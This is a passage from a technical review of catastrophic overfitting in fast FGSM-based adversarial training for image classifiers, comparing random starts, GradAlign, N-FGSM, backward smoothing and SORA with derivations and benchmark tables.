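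A quick PGD test can also be too weak to detect a collapse. When Pan tested a collapsing network with three PGD steps of 2/255, its measured accuracy rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating it. Three such steps can move a pixel only 6/255 from its starting value, and they depend on the same misleading gradients that defeat FGSM. In another of Pan's runs, with a different one-step method, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test set disappeared. PGD with a few steps is good at detecting the usual kind of collapse, but passing such a test doesn't prove that a network is robust.

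*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) uses an attack in which each step moves part of the way toward the corner of the box that the current gradient indicates. If the gradient keeps its direction, the perturbation ends near a corner and is long. If the gradient changes direction, the moves partly cancel and the perturbation is shorter. The perturbations became shorter as a zero-start network collapsed, and two steps were enough to show this even though the attack fooled the network on only 16% of images.

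Most researchers now select the final network in a similar way. For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained each CIFAR-10 network for 100 epochs and kept the version with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images. The table shows averages over three runs, with accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
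| FGSM, zero start | 37.28% | 0.30 | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 5.33 | 32 |
| PGD | 44.33% | 0.08 | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 0.15 | 117 |

The last row is the fairer comparison, because Pan and Yao also averaged the FGSM networks' weights over the course of training. There, random-start FGSM is about seven points behind PGD and takes a little over a quarter of the time. Its results also varied far more between runs than the other methods' did, which Pan and Yao attribute to catastrophic overfitting and sensitivity to the random start.

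### The coverage explanation

Wong and colleagues proposed that training examples need to cover the whole box of perturbations an attacker can use. With a zero start, or with a step of 2ε, every example is at a corner of the box. With R+FGSM, every pixel changes by −ε, 0 or ε. The network can then learn a boundary that gives the correct label at those values but not between them.

They supported this by attacking a robust network and a collapsed one with PGD and plotting how far each pixel had moved. In the robust network, most changes were close to the limit of ±ε. In the collapsed one, more changes were in between, where training had never placed an example. Kim and colleagues also saw the average size of PGD's changes fall during a collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) deliberately caused collapses by lengthening the step after a random start. On the group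 of images that collapsed first, the loss was highest in the middle of the box.

The folded margin from the earlier illustration shows how coverage could help. The hidden error there runs from s = 0.21 to s = 0.79, between the clean image at 0 and the FGSM point at 1. Suppose the attack starts at a random position between −1 and 1, takes a step of 1.25 and clips the result to the same range. The roughly 27% of starts that fall between −1 and −0.46 end inside the error. Starts beyond s = 0.5 have a reversed gradient, so they step backward and end on the far side of the clean image, where the label is correct. About one attack in four would therefore give training an example from the hidden error, which training could then correct.

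The next table repeats the calculation for other steps, as multiples of the radius, and sets it beside the CIFAR-10 results.

| Start | Step | Attacks that end in the hidden error | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 1 | 29% | 44% |
| Random | 1.25 | 27% | 46% |
| Random | 1.5 | 14% | 0% |
| Random | 2 | 0% | 0% |

The illustration agrees with the experiment except at a step of 1.5, or 12/255. At that step size, one attack in seven still finds the error in the illustration, but the real networks collapsed. They may have collapsed because partial coverage is not enough, or for a reason unrelated to coverage.

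The MNIST ablation raises a similar doubt. If R+FGSM takes a full step of length 1, an attack that starts at −0.5 ends at s = 0.5, the worst point of the fold. Half of the attacks would start at −0.5, so this version should correct the error quickly, but it had the lowest average of the four.

The illustration also has only one coordinate, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with its own random shift. These shifts almost cancel along the FGSM direction. With a step of 1.25ε and an unchanged gradient direction, nearly every attack ends about 86% of the way to the FGSM point and off to one side, so the endpoints do not spread out along the line as they do in the illustration. They do not fill the box either, since every value moves at least ε/4 in the direction of the gradient. Within six months, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had disputed the explanation by showing that PGD-trained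 networks stayed robust even though every training example was at a corner of the box.

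## Why the random start helps, and when it fails

Andriushchenko and Flammarion disputed the coverage explanation in a larger study of when and why FGSM training produces robust networks. For each method and each radius from 1/255 to 16/255, in steps of 1/255, they trained five PreAct ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture as Wong and colleagues. They tested each network at its training radius on 1,000 images, using 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

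FGSM training with a zero start worked up to a radius of 6/255. With a random start and the step of 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues recommended, it worked up to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Early stopping recovered only part of the lost accuracy. At 16/255, random-start training with early stopping reached 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, random-start training failed at 8/255.

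The random start therefore raises the radius at which the collapse occurs but does not rule it out. An explanation of why the random start helps should also explain why it can still fail at larger radii.

### Training only on the corners of the box

If training examples have to cover the whole box of allowed perturbations, a network trained only on the corners should fail. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this prediction by modifying ten-step PGD training. After the attack found a perturbation, they set every pixel change to +ε or −ε, keeping its sign, and trained the network on the resulting corner.

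At a radius of 8/255, these networks reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Zero-start FGSM training, which also uses only corners, had 0% robust accuracy.

A network can therefore become robust without training on examples from inside the box. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether variety helps a one-step attack. Against a robust network, PGD already moves most pixels to the edge of their range, so moving the rest there changed the examples only slightly. PGD also uses ten gradients to choose among the 2³⁰⁷² corners, which lets it find harmful ones that FGSM misses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that this search matters more than variety. Random-start FGSM doesn't search this way, so they needed another explanation for its success.

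### Shorter perturbations

One explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. FGSM with a zero start changes every pixel value by the full ε. With a random start, some pixel values first move in the direction opposite to the gradient step, and the step ends before their total change reaches ε.

Their first lemma gives the size of this effect. For an image with d values and a step α between 0 and 2ε, the average straight-line length of the perturbation is at most

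√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

To derive it, take one pixel value whose gradient is positive. After the step, a share α/(2ε) of the random starts are at the edge, where the squared change is ε², and the rest are spread evenly between α − ε and ε. The average squared change is therefore

(1/2ε) · [αε² + ∫ t² dt from α − ε to ε] = ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

A negative gradient gives the same result by symmetry. The square root of the sum of the d values is the root-mean-square length, and the average length cannot exceed it. With thousands of values, the two lengths are almost equal.

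For the recommended step of 1.25ε, the terms sum to 0.333 + 0.781 − 0.326 = 0.789 in units of ε². Taking the square root gives a typical change per pixel of 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. With a step of 2ε, the typical change is exactly ε, so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation.

The derivation assumes that each pixel's gradient sign does not depend on that pixel's random shift. This is reasonable when the loss is nearly linear, but it can fail when the loss is curved. For example, if the gradient always pointed away from the clean image, a step of ε would take every pixel to the edge of its allowed range, and the perturbation would have the same length as with a zero start.

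The perturbation's length matters because FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss. To second order, the error grows with the square of the length, so shortening a perturbation to 0.89 of its length without changing its direction reduces the error by about 21%.

ReLU networks have no useful second derivatives, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured the error directly on 512 test images. They started with perturbations at corners of the box and set a growing share of the entries to zero. This shortened each perturbation while leaving its largest pixel change at ε. The error depended strongly on the perturbation's length and was larger for FGSM perturbations than for random ones. *Understanding generalization and robustness in modern deep learning* (Andriushchenko, 2024) reproduces these plots. Their vertical scale runs to 5 for an ordinary network but only to 0.13 for a PGD-trained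 one.

The lemma is also consistent with which of Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs at 8/255 succeeded and which failed. The third column of the table is calculated from the formula above.

| Start | Step | Typical change per pixel | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 44% |
| Random | 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 46% |
| Random | 12/255 | 7.6/255 | 0% |
| Random | 16/255 | 8.0/255 | 0% |
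| Zero | 8/255 | 8.0/255 | 0% |

Coverage does not easily explain the third row, because that row is closer in length to the failures below it than to the successes above it.

### The same length without randomness

If the random start helps only by shortening the perturbation, a shorter step from the clean image should work just as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with plain FGSM using a step of 7/255, which matches the typical length of the random-start perturbations, and tested them at 8/255. All three methods in the table used early stopping.

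| Training | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, step 8/255 | 36.35% | 1.74 |
| FGSM, zero start, step 7/255 | 45.35% | 0.48 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 45.60% | 0.19 |

Shortening the step by an eighth gave almost all the benefit of the random start. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also found that FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse with a small step such as 4/255.

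The comparison shows that randomness is not necessary for a good result, but it does not show that the two methods are equally stable. Zero-start training with a step of 7/255 is the same as ordinary FGSM training at a radius of 7/255, which is just above the 6/255 at which FGSM training works without early stopping. A shorter step also means that the network trains only on a smaller box, so at larger radii it is less robust than a PGD-trained network.

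Another result gives reason to doubt that perturbation length explains everything. By the lemma, random-start training at a radius of 9/255 typically changes each pixel by 0.89 × 9/255, or 8.0/255. Zero-start training at 8/255 changes each pixel by the same amount, yet it collapsed while the random-start training worked.

A random-start attack computes its gradient at the shifted image and relies on a straight-line approximation around that point, so length may be better measured from there than from the clean image. The distance to the final image is then even greater. By a calculation like the one above, it is typically 0.95ε per pixel for a step of 1.25ε, or 8.6/255 at a radius of 9/255. The random start must therefore do something more than shorten the perturbation. N-FGSM, a 2022 method that Pan and Yao describe as drawing its noise from a range wider than the box, later challenged the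 length explanation more directly.

### Gradient alignment

Shorter perturbations should matter less if the loss is linear and more if it is strongly curved. To follow this during training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment as the average of

cos(∇ₓℓ(x, y), ∇ₓℓ(x + η, y))

over images x and random points η drawn uniformly from the box. The value is 1 if the gradient points the same way at both places and 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular.

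Alignment differs from input curvature because the cosine ignores the gradient's length. In logistic regression, the alignment is exactly 1 even though the loss is curved. The gradient is perpendicular to the contours of the loss, so high alignment means that the contours near an image have nearly the same orientation. With two classes, the boundary is one of these contours, so alignment is in this respect a better guide to its shape than the unscaled Hessian of the loss.

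They measured alignment on test images while training a ResNet-18 at 8/255. In the zero-start run that lost its robustness around the 23rd epoch, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within that epoch, so the typical angle between the two gradients grew from about 18 degrees to about 87. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations also dropped. With PGD training, alignment decreased only gradually.

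A fold along the FGSM line cannot by itself produce an alignment of 0.05. In the earlier illustration, the margin depends only on the position s along that line. Random shifts in 3,072 pixel values nearly cancel in that direction, typically moving s by only about 0.01, so the gradient would barely change. The low alignment means that the gradient also changes when the image moves in random directions, so the collapsed network's loss is bent in many directions at once. This agrees with the errors that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli later found away from the FGSM line.

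### Which comes first?

Measurements taken once per epoch are too infrequent to show whether the fall in alignment causes the collapse or results from it. Teymourian and colleagues tracked a zero-start run batch by batch in 2026. Gradient alignment began to drop at about batch 3775, as did the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of the training attack. Accuracy under FGSM and PGD did not visibly diverge until around batch 3825. The loss therefore bent before PGD could exploit it, as expected if bending leads to the collapse.

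Sivashankar found a different pattern in a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained at 16/255. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD kept rising after alignment had fallen considerably. Accuracy later declined, then recovered while alignment was close to zero. When a penalty kept alignment high, accuracy did not decline.

That exception is not strong evidence against the usual pattern. The network was much less accurate than a ResNet, and the attack used only ten steps. When gradients vary so much over short distances, ten steps of PGD may miss errors that a stronger attack would find.

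### A collapse caused by one filter

Deep networks have so many weights that it is hard to see what changes during a collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore trained a very small network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 10/255. It had one convolutional layer with four 3-by-3 filters, followed by ReLUs and one fully connected layer.

The smaller, shallower network collapsed around the sixth epoch in the same way as the ResNet. Its gradient alignment and its accuracy under PGD fell together, and its loss under PGD grew about tenfold while its loss under FGSM decreased. Catastrophic overfitting therefore doesn't require a deep network or a very large number of weights.

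One of the four filters had become a version of the Laplace filter, which image-processing software uses to detect edges. It compares a pixel with its neighbors, so it barely responds to smooth areas and responds strongly to abrupt changes. It therefore amplifies random noise, which changes abruptly from one pixel to the next. After the collapse, this filter and the weights that carry its output grew much larger, while the other three filters did not.

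The filter changes the gradient through its ReLUs. A ReLU passes the gradient on only where its input is positive. For a network with one filter, the cosine between the gradients at x and x + η is

Σ uᵢ² aᵢ bᵢ / √(Σ uᵢ² aᵢ · Σ uᵢ² bᵢ),

where i runs over the patches of the image and uᵢ is the weight on the filter's output at patch i. The value aᵢ is 1 if the ReLU is on for the clean patch and 0 if it is off, and bᵢ is the same for the noisy patch.

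Suppose there are 1,000 patches with equal weights. The Laplace-like filter gave mostly negative outputs on clean images, so assume only 10 of its ReLUs are on. A little noise switched on nearly half of the filter's ReLUs, say 500. Even if the original 10 all stay on, the cosine is 10/√(10 × 500), or 0.14. An ordinary filter might have 500 ReLUs on before and after the noise, with 490 in common, which gives a cosine of 0.98.

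When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the Laplace-like filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse. This is good evidence that the filter caused the loss of alignment in this network. They could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks, so the mechanism there may be different or spread over many filters.

### Why FGSM training starts well

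FGSM training usually works for a while before it collapses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain this with a second lemma about networks whose weights are still random. It covers a single convolutional layer with zero biases, independent normal weights, and image patches z whose pixel values are uniform between 0 and 1. As the numbers of filters and patches grow, gradient alignment is at least

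max { 1 − √2 · (E[exp(−⟨w/‖w‖, z⟩²/ε²)])^½, 0.5 },

where w is a random filter and E averages over filters and patches.

The inner product ⟨w/‖w‖, z⟩ is the filter's response to the patch, divided by the filter's norm. If this value is large in magnitude compared with ε, noise within the box rarely changes its sign, so the ReLU usually stays in the same on or off state and the gradient stays the same. The exponential is then close to zero and the bound is close to 1.

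The value 0.5 comes from a simpler argument. If a ReLU is on for the clean patch, noise can switch it off only by lowering the response by more than its current value. The noise is equally likely to raise or lower the response, so the ReLU stays on at least half the time, however large the noise is.

For patches of the size used in the experiments, numerical estimates of alignment are between 0.7 and 1 for every radius up to 0.1, about three times the usual radius of 8/255. The ResNet-18's alignment also started high, at 0.85, although the lemma does not cover deep networks. FGSM's approximation is therefore fairly accurate when training begins. The lemma does not predict when training will change the weights enough to make the approximation inaccurate.

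### GradAlign

If low alignment makes FGSM fail, keeping alignment high should allow it to work with a zero start and a full step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty called GradAlign to the training loss:

ℓ(x + δ_FGSM, y) + λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓℓ(x, y), ∇ₓℓ(x + η, y))].

For each image x, training draws one random offset η, compares the gradients at x and x + η, and adds a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes their directions closer together. Local linearity regularization instead searches for the point where a straight-line approximation of the loss is worst.

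The penalty contains gradients with respect to the pixels, so training must differentiate those gradients again with respect to the weights. This makes training about three times slower than ordinary FGSM training. The table gives robust accuracy without early stopping, averaged over five runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
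| FGSM, random start | 45.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% | 42.1% | 24.0% |
| Free, m = 8 | 45.9% | 0.0% | 43.2% | 18.5% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 9.9% | 47.3% | 14.3% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 47.8% | 29.8% | 47.0% | 31.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% | 52.1% | 38.3% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in every column. The networks behind the 18.5% for free training on SVHN gave every image the same label, so that figure does not reflect real robustness. Two-step PGD training had a standard deviation of about 14 points at the larger radius on each dataset, so it probably collapsed in some runs but not others.

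At 8/255, two-step PGD training was slightly more robust than FGSM with GradAlign and, judging by the number of gradients, should take about half as long. The GradAlign penalty is more useful at larger radii, where two-step PGD is no longer reliable, but ten-step PGD was still 4 to 14 points ahead of FGSM with GradAlign there.

AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the GradAlign networks on CIFAR-10 from 47.6% to 44.5% at 8/255 and from 28.9% to 20.6% at 16/255. Despite the large drop at 16/255, these networks kept much of their robustness. Random-start networks fell to 42.8% at 8/255. The choice of λ slightly favors GradAlign because the researchers picked the best values at 8/255 and 16/255 using the test sets. But the exact value mattered little, since any λ between 0.25 and 4 gave at least 26% accuracy under PGD at 16/255.

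They also tested whether longer training or larger radii would make networks trained with GradAlign collapse. At 8/255, the networks did not collapse even after 200 epochs, whereas all of Li and colleagues' random-start networks collapsed far sooner. At 24/255 and 32/255, the networks showed no sign of collapse, and their robust accuracy was 17.1% and 12.9%. These radii are too large to be useful, since the network trained at 32/255 classified only 23.1% of clean images correctly.

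### Straight gradients are not enough

When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added GradAlign to ordinary training on clean images, robustness hardly improved. The penalty constrains only the direction of the gradient, so the loss can still be steep. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at the corner of the box that FGSM picks, and GradAlign keeps that corner close to the worst one.

Other penalties on the gradient can also protect FGSM training. The researchers tried the squared length of the gradient and the curvature penalty from CURE.

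| Penalty added to FGSM training | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| CURE | 47.3% | 25.4% |
| GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |

All three penalties prevented the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255, the gradient-length penalty gave results that varied widely between runs, while the other two gave consistent results. A small gradient is therefore a less reliable safeguard against the collapse than one that changes little across the box, even though the earlier experiments on curvature found that smaller gradients contributed more to robustness. The findings are compatible because smaller gradients make a given perturbation less harmful, while stable gradients help a one-step attack find a harmful perturbation.

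A penalty can also restrict the network too much. Teymourian and colleagues argue that many methods for preventing the collapse make the network less flexible and lower its clean accuracy. Networks trained with GradAlign at 8/255 were 81.0% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 84.3% for random-start FGSM. Ten-step PGD training also gave a lower clean accuracy, 81.9%.

### Adapting the step to the loss

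Another option is to let the loss bend but shorten the attack's step when it does. SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues proposed in 2026, estimates how far a step can go before the loss stops rising. Let g be the gradient, p its sign and H the Hessian. To second order, a step of size α changes the loss by

α gᵀp + ½α² pᵀHp.

If the curvature pᵀHp is negative, this is largest at α = −gᵀp / (pᵀHp). If the curvature is zero or positive, the loss keeps rising, so the attack should take the longest step allowed.

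If the loss is the negative of the folded margin from the earlier illustration, its slope at the clean image is 6 and its second derivative is −12. The formula then gives a step of 0.5, which lands exactly on the worst point, while a full FGSM step goes past it.

SORA estimates the curvature by comparing the gradients at the start and end of the step. Training already computes the first gradient for the attack and the second during the weight update, so the comparison adds almost no computation. SORA applies the resulting step size to the next batch, after the weights have changed slightly.

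On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SORA almost always used the longest step, which suggests that the loss stayed nearly linear. On PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, it adjusted the step continually, and the full method reached 45.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD. SORA also draws a random step size for each pixel value. Removing this randomness lowered accuracy only to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive step size instead lowered it to 17.2%, so adapting the step mattered far more than randomizing it. Both reduced versions kept the random start, so the experiment does not test whether SORA needs one.

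### When the random start is unnecessary or harmful

PGD training can work without a random start. Using two-step PGD with a step size of ε/2 on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 48.4% robust accuracy from a zero start and 45.1% from a random one. Increasing the step size to ε raised the random-start result to 48.1%, which was still no better than the zero start's 48.4%. They also used a zero start for their ten-step PGD training.

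On ImageNet, a random start did not help FGSM training either. The table shows the robust accuracy of ResNet-50 networks trained without early stopping.

| Radius | FGSM, zero start | FGSM, random start | FGSM with GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% | 41.4% |
| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% | 30.5% |
| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% | 20.3% |

Wong and colleagues used the first two radii to show that random-start training works on ImageNet. Zero-start training did slightly better at both, so their success on ImageNet did not depend on the random start.

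At 6/255, the random-start network collapsed after about three epochs and the zero-start network did not. Neither explanation predicts this, since the random start gives more varied examples and, by the lemma, shortens the typical change per pixel from 6/255 to 5.3/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds because that would have taken too much computation, so this run may have been unlucky. It still shows that a random start does not always prevent collapse.

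At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, full-step FGSM training needs something to keep its one-step approximation accurate. Of the additions that usually work, a random start takes the least computation. A shorter step, a penalty on changes in the gradient, or a step size that adapts to the loss can also keep the approximation accurate, so the random start is not strictly necessary.

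## Using stronger noise in single-step training

The usual random start draws noise from inside the box of allowed perturbations and clips the final perturbation to the same box. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, removed both limits. Their method, N-FGSM, still computes only one gradient per attack, but it avoids catastrophic overfitting at radii where the usual random start fails to prevent it.

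### Two changes to the random start

N-FGSM draws noise η with each entry uniform between −k and k, and trains on

x + η + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(x + η, y)).

By default, k = 2ε and α = ε, so a pixel value can change by up to 3ε. The researchers treat the noise as data augmentation, like cropping or flipping an image, and attack the noisy image as if it were the original. They therefore see no reason to keep the result close to the clean image.

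Clipping would also cancel much of the gradient step. If noise has already pushed a pixel value past the edge of the box, the gradient step cannot move it any further in that direction. At the default settings, clipping would reduce the average movement along the gradient step from ε to ε/2. In training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clipping lowered robust accuracy, and stronger noise made the drop larger.

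The next table shows how noise and step size interact at 8/255 without clipping. The network is a PreActResNet-18, tested with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Noise k | Step 0.75ε | Step ε | Step 1.25ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | 44.1% | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| ε | 44.4% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| 2ε | 44.4% | 48.1% | 49.8% |

Training with longer steps requires more noise. With noise up to ε, training remains stable at a step of 1.25ε but collapses at 1.5ε. At the default step, even noise of ε/2 is enough, so the stronger noise matters mainly at larger radii. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave almost identical results, although it is unbounded.

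### Results across radii

de Jorge and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks with each method at a range of radii, three times each, and tested them with the same PGD attack.

| Dataset and radius | FGSM, random start | GradAlign | N-FGSM | PGD, 2 steps | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.1% | 48.1% | 48.1% | 49.6% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 0.0% | 34.5% | 36.4% | 38.1% | 39.9% |
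| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.0% | 26.6% | 27.7% | 9.6% | 32.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 0.0% | 25.8% | 26.5% | 27.4% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 0.0% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 16.6% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.0% | 43.9% | 45.6% | 20.7% | 54.0% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.0% | 23.6% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 37.7% |

N-FGSM matched or slightly beat GradAlign, the penalty on changes in gradient direction, in every row. GradAlign networks were more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 (81.9% vs. 80.6%). Ten-step PGD training was 3 to 5 points ahead of N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 8 to 12 on SVHN.

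De Jorge and colleagues estimated that GradAlign training takes three times as long as N-FGSM training. Pan and Yao later measured 5,612 seconds for GradAlign and 1,941 for N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 2.9. De Jorge and colleagues also describe ten-step PGD as requiring ten times as much computation as N-FGSM, but this counts only the attack. Including the weight update, PGD takes 11 gradient computations and N-FGSM takes 2, a ratio of 5.5.

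N-FGSM also did not collapse during 200 epochs of training at 8/255, which is long enough for training with the usual random start to collapse. Its robust accuracy fell gradually from 48.5% to 36.6%, but this was ordinary overfitting.

The default settings do not work everywhere. With a WideResNet-28-10, training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 required raising the noise to 4ε, and training on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255 required a shorter step.

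On ImageNet at 6/255, robust accuracy was 17.1% with N-FGSM, 16.5% with the usual random start and 0.1% with a zero start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that the random start failed at this radius and the zero start did not, so which start fails may depend on the training schedule or on chance. N-FGSM's small lead is weak evidence that stronger noise helps, because its ImageNet runs used noise no larger than the box and a learning-rate schedule that happened to suit it.

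### Longer perturbations that do not cause a collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had argued that a random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation. N-FGSM makes it longer. If the sign of a pixel's gradient does not depend on that pixel's noise, the noise and the step are uncorrelated, and their average squares simply add:

average squared length = d · (k²/3 + α²),

where d is the number of pixel values. At the default settings this is (7/3)dε², or a typical change of 1.53ε per pixel value. The table compares this with the other two starts, and also gives the distance from the point where the attack takes its gradient.

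| Training | Typical change from the clean image | Typical change from the gradient's location | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | ε | ε | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start, step 1.25ε | 0.89ε | 0.95ε | 46.1% |
| N-FGSM | 1.53ε | ε | 48.1% |

Shorter perturbations therefore cannot be the whole reason that noise helps. The explanation also fails if we measure the perturbation from the noisy image, because N-FGSM then takes the same full step as zero-start FGSM, which collapses.

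In control experiments, neither noise nor a longer FGSM step was enough alone. Training on noise without an attack gave some robustness at small radii but little at larger ones. When the FGSM step was lengthened without adding noise, robustness still collapsed.

Step length still matters, since a step that is too long for the amount of noise causes training to collapse. Shortening the perturbation can also prevent collapse, but it weakens the attack more than strong noise does. In another test, de Jorge and colleagues multiplied each pixel's change in random-start FGSM by a random number between 0 and 1. Training no longer collapsed at any radius they tried, but a WideResNet reached only 39.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 49.5% for N-FGSM.

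### What the noise might do

de Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise indirectly keeps the loss close to linear. They plotted the loss around a test image, with one axis along the FGSM direction and the other along a random direction. The surface was smooth for N-FGSM and GradAlign, and badly distorted for the collapsed FGSM networks. These plots are their only direct evidence of local linearity, and they did not report gradient alignment or input curvature for N-FGSM.

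Their other measurements are consistent with this account. After a collapse, the average length of the loss gradient grew by several orders of magnitude, while it stayed small for N-FGSM and ten-step PGD. The perturbations produced for the same image in successive epochs also pointed in many more different directions after a collapse than they did with N-FGSM or PGD. A network with gradients like these is unlikely to have a flat loss surface, but the measurements do not show how the noise prevents the change.

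Teymourian and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of stronger noise to more varied starting points. Doubling the noise range on CIFAR-10 makes the space of possible starting points 2³⁰⁷² times larger, and they argue that this keeps the network from adapting to one perturbation size. But de Jorge and colleagues' first table shows no benefit from doubling the range from ε to 2ε when ε is 8/255. The perturbation's total length also changes by only about 1% between draws, because the random differences average out across 3,072 independent entries, so any benefit from variety must come from variety in direction.

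### The random start as smoothing

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had proposed another explanation, based on optimization theory, in *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, before N-FGSM. A smoother loss lets an attack take a longer step without overshooting the peak.

Adding noise and averaging makes a function smoother. The averaged loss is

ℓᵤ(x) = average over ξ of ℓ(x + uξ),

where each entry of ξ is uniform between −1 and 1. In one dimension, its second derivative is [ℓ′(x + u) − ℓ′(x − u)] / (2u). For the function |x|, which has a sharp corner at zero, averaging replaces the corner with a parabola of curvature 1/u. Doubling the noise halves the curvature. Random-start FGSM corresponds to drawing a single ξ, with u = ε, and taking one step.

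Chen and colleagues tracked how much the attack raised the loss during training on CIFAR-10. With a zero start, the attack eventually lowered the loss. With a random start, it raised the loss almost as much as PGD did, apart from occasional failures. The input Hessian's largest eigenvalue was also generally smaller at randomly shifted images than at clean ones.

They argue that their account includes the perturbation-length explanation, since a shorter step is also safer on a curved surface. Their account fits N-FGSM better, because it predicts that more noise permits longer steps. However, it has a gap, because each attack draws only one noisy point and so follows the original loss, with all its bends, rather than the average over the noise. Any smoothing would have to build up over many batches as the noisy examples change the weights.

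Chen and colleagues wanted stronger smoothing too, but assumed that the noise had to stay inside the box. Their method, backward smoothing, therefore chooses the start more carefully:

1. Add a small random vector to the network's class scores for the clean image.
2. Take one gradient step to find a perturbation inside the box that moves the network's output toward those altered scores.
3. From there, take a second gradient step that moves the output away from the output for the clean image.
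4. Train with the TRADES loss, which penalizes the difference between the two outputs.

The next table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255, under 100-step PGD.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 46.3% | 82 |
| TRADES, 2 steps | 48.8% | 164 |
| Backward smoothing | 52.5% | 164 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 51.1% | 430 |
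| TRADES, 10 steps | 52.7% | 482 |

Backward smoothing is not strictly a single-step method, because its attack uses two gradients. The fairest comparison is with two-step TRADES, which uses the same loss and takes the same time. Choosing the attack's starting point through the class scores added 3.7 points of robust accuracy over two-step TRADES. On a larger WideResNet, backward smoothing reached 51.1% under AutoAttack, two points behind ten-step TRADES.

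### What SORA measures

SORA, the 2026 method that shortens its step when the loss curves, also adds a random start and does not clip the total change to the box. Teymourian and colleagues use two related curvature measurements, but only one sets the step size.

The first, PertAlign, is the cosine between the loss gradients at the start and end of the attack step. For a small step α in direction p, the sign of the gradient g, they show that

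1 − PertAlign ≈ ½α² ‖h⊥‖², with h = Hp / ‖g‖.

H is the input Hessian, and h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to the gradient. PertAlign therefore measures how much the gradient turns and is unaffected by changes in its length. Dividing by ‖g‖ removes the effect of the loss's scale. A fall in PertAlign means the loss contours are changing direction along the attack's path.

Gradient alignment is the same comparison for a random shift. It was usually higher than PertAlign during training, as we would expect if most of the curvature lies in a few directions that attacks tend to follow.

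SORA sets its step with the second measurement, the slope along the attack direction at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start:

v = pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁,

where g′ is the gradient at the end. The ratio is 1 if the loss is linear, 0 if the attack ends at a peak, and −1 if the slope has fully reversed, as in the folded boundary illustrated earlier. SORA keeps a moving average of v over batches and sets the largest step to

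α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v)).

When v is 1 or more, SORA uses a step of 2ε. At a radius of 8/255, it starts to shorten the step once v falls below about 0.68. At v = −1, the step is at most 0.01, or 2.55/255. SORA's step only approximates the best one, because the exact formula for a quadratic loss uses the current step size where SORA uses the constant 0.02.

SORA draws each pixel's step uniformly between 0 and α*. When α* is 2ε, the typical change per pixel value is 1.29ε, including the random start. SORA is thus a second method that trains on longer perturbations than zero-start FGSM without collapsing.

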